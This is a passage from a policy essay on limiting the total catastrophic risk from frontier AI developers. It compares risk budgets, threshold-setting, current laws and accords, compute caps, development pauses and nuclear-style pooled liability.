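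This duty conflicts with trading. If the twelve careful developers could sell what they didn't use, the buyers could raise the total back to the ceiling. A regulator must choose between reducing risk at the lowest cost and reducing it wherever practicable.

Some risks may deserve no share of the total. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing the risk from them. A government could likewise ban an AI capability, but the ban wouldn't bring the risk to zero, because a developer may fail to notice that its model has the capability.

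Refusing to name a limit doesn't remove the moral problem either. Koessler and colleagues observe that a company necessarily accepts some risk to others whenever it decides to release a model. Without a ceiling, the risk from those decisions can keep adding up. The moral objection is hardest to answer for extinction, because nobody could compensate the victims and nobody can opt out.

Who chooses the number therefore matters even more. The experts on Saeri's panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governance bodies most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk limits. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also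 wanted outsiders to be able to verify the thresholds and governments to be able to enforce them.

### Newcomers and optimistic estimates

Established companies might welcome a budget that keeps competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Dividing the budget according to companies' past risk would create such a moat, though reserving a share for newcomers or letting allowances expire would make it easier for them to enter.

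Optimistic self-assessment is harder to prevent. Schuett and colleagues found broad agreement that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. Collman and colleagues think an honest estimate would discourage investors and alarm politicians. Even without lying, a company that commissions five independent estimates with the tenfold uncertainty described above and submits the lowest will typically report about a fifth of the true risk.

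The workshop participants discussed several remedies. Developers could build the first version of a risk model, and outside evaluators with their own information could challenge it. No organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest assigning evaluators at random, so that a company can't choose a favourable one.

A regulator can also reward honest measurement by applying the limit to the top of the range. The developer with a central estimate of 1 in 50,000 fails if its uncertainty is tenfold, because the top of its range is 1 in 5,000. If better evidence narrows the uncertainty to a factor of three, the top falls to about 1 in 17,000 and the developer passes. But good evidence costs money, so this rule favors rich companies unless somebody helps newcomers pay for tests.

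### What the current rules and agreements cover

The main laws and agreements on frontier AI mostly regulate developers one at a time, and none contains a ceiling on their combined risk:

| Rule or agreement | What it does | One developer or the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adds duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Each model and its provider |
| California's SB 53 | Requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the results | Each developer |
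| New York's RAISE Act | Requires safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents | Each developer |
| Illinois bill, as of 2025 | Would have companies publish safety plans and undergo yearly outside audits | Each developer |
| White House accord | Commits six companies to controls and audits | Each signatory |
| US–China dialogue | Lets two governments exchange information and warnings | Neither |

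The EU has the strongest powers of these. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can fine the provider of such a model, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission could use these powers to lower the total risk, but the Act sets no figure for that total, and under the EU Code each company defines its own risk tiers.

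SB 53 has the same threshold as OpenAI's framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one event, so it too leaves out smaller incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and recommends that governments be able to revise both the values and what they measure. A threshold that fell as AI use grew would come closer to a budget. The report also recommends systems for reporting harm from AI in use. An authority that received reports from every developer could at least see whether the yearly number of incidents was rising.

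Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement on four layers of checks for each company: controls on its models, a team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to Baker Botts, the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

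At a meeting with government officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These dates make the accord more concrete, but each company hires its own auditor, and no auditor has the task of adding up the risks of all six. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly and could compare estimates at those meetings.

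### Can a national budget work?

No single government has authority over every developer. Suppose eight of the thirteen developers are in one country, and its rules halve the risk from each of them. The worldwide total falls by 31%. But if the rules also drive work to foreign developers that are four times as dangerous as the domestic ones were before the rules, moving a seventh of the country's work abroad cancels the whole reduction.

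This objection applies to any costly national safety rule, including a per-unit target. It is stronger when the work can move abroad more easily. A country with a large market can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does, though these don't cover a model that a company uses only in its own country. Leakage also matters less if foreign developers are about as careful as domestic ones. If foreign developers were as dangerous as domestic ones had been before the rules, the safety gain would disappear only if all the work moved.

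A worldwide budget would need an agreement that includes the United States and China. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks would cover good practice in testing advanced models, human control and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

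After President Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A joint ceiling would require comparable national estimates. Shared testing methods would make those estimates easier to compare, but neither government has proposed a joint ceiling.

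The workshop participants discussed an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the work of many independent research groups. They also noted that the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. A similar body for AI could publish a range for the worldwide total even if it had no power to enforce a limit, but it would face the same pressure.

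### Limiting computing power, pace or the number of developers

A cap on the total computing power that developers use for training could hold down total risk without anyone having to estimate that risk, and it may be the simplest such measure to check. Because computing power can be counted, developers could trade shares of the cap with less room for favourable assumptions than if they traded estimated probabilities of disaster.

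But computing power is a poor proxy for risk. The experts in Schuett's survey disagreed about thresholds based on computing power, which some considered easy to verify and others considered easy to game and quick to become obsolete. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved each year, a fixed cap would allow 32 times as many such models after five years, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap. A cap on training also does not limit the use of existing models.

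Governments could instead limit how fast AI advances. Suppose each new generation of models doubles the yearly risk, while better defences halve it every year. If a new generation appears every six months, the risk doubles each year. If one appears every year, the risk stays level. Slowing down can therefore control the total without anyone knowing its size, but only if defences improve in the meantime. Somebody also has to define a generation and make sure no developer skips ahead in secret.

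Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to go further. VOA reported that in November 2026 she called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. A pause would stop new models from adding to the risk, but people would keep using existing models and might find more dangerous uses for them.

Licensing each developer, like licensing each reactor, doesn't by itself limit total risk. A government could also fix the number of licences. This is easy to enforce, but it creates the barrier to new competitors that Ferguson warned about, and five licensed companies with twice as many users could still cause twice as many accidents.

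### Pooled liability on the nuclear model

A government can also make companies pay for each other's accidents. The American example is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which compensates victims of reactor accidents in two layers:

1. The operator of each large nuclear site buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the damage exceeds that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident. They pay in instalments of at most about $25 million per reactor a year.

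With about 95 reactors, the second layer totals about $15 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has to decide what to do about any further damage. The insurance also covers suppliers, so victims don't have to work out whether a faulty valve or a careless operator was to blame. Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, well within the first layer, and no accident has yet needed the second.

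The second layer gives every operator a financial interest in the safety of the whole fleet. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that uses up the entire fund. With 95 reactors, the expected cost of the second layer is $1.5 million a year per reactor. With 400, it is $6.3 million, so each operator's expected cost rises with the total risk. The cost per reactor rises this way only if the damage exceeds the fund. If every accident caused $10 billion in damage, a larger fleet would have more accidents, but more reactors would share each bill, so the expected cost per reactor would stay the same.

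The scheme doesn't limit the number of accidents. An operator that makes its own reactor safer saves very little on the second layer, because the other 94 reactors account for nearly all of its expected bill. It has more to gain from pressing the whole industry to improve. Because liability is capped, operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents, which are the ones a total risk budget most needs to prevent.

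An AI pool would have fewer members and possibly larger claims. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each had to contribute up to $10 billion, the fund would total at most $60 billion, less than the $100 billion loss in Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe. If several companies' models shared a flaw, each company could also face its own claims while having to contribute to the others'. The law would also need a rule for whose insurance pays first if an attacker had used two companies' models or a customer had retrained one.

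The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior US officials set up in October 2026, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. Those laws could make each company pay for harm it causes, but they wouldn't give it a stake in its competitors' safety. Neither liability nor a shared stake does much about the most extreme risks, because a company doesn't expect to pay damages after a catastrophe that destroys it along with everyone else.
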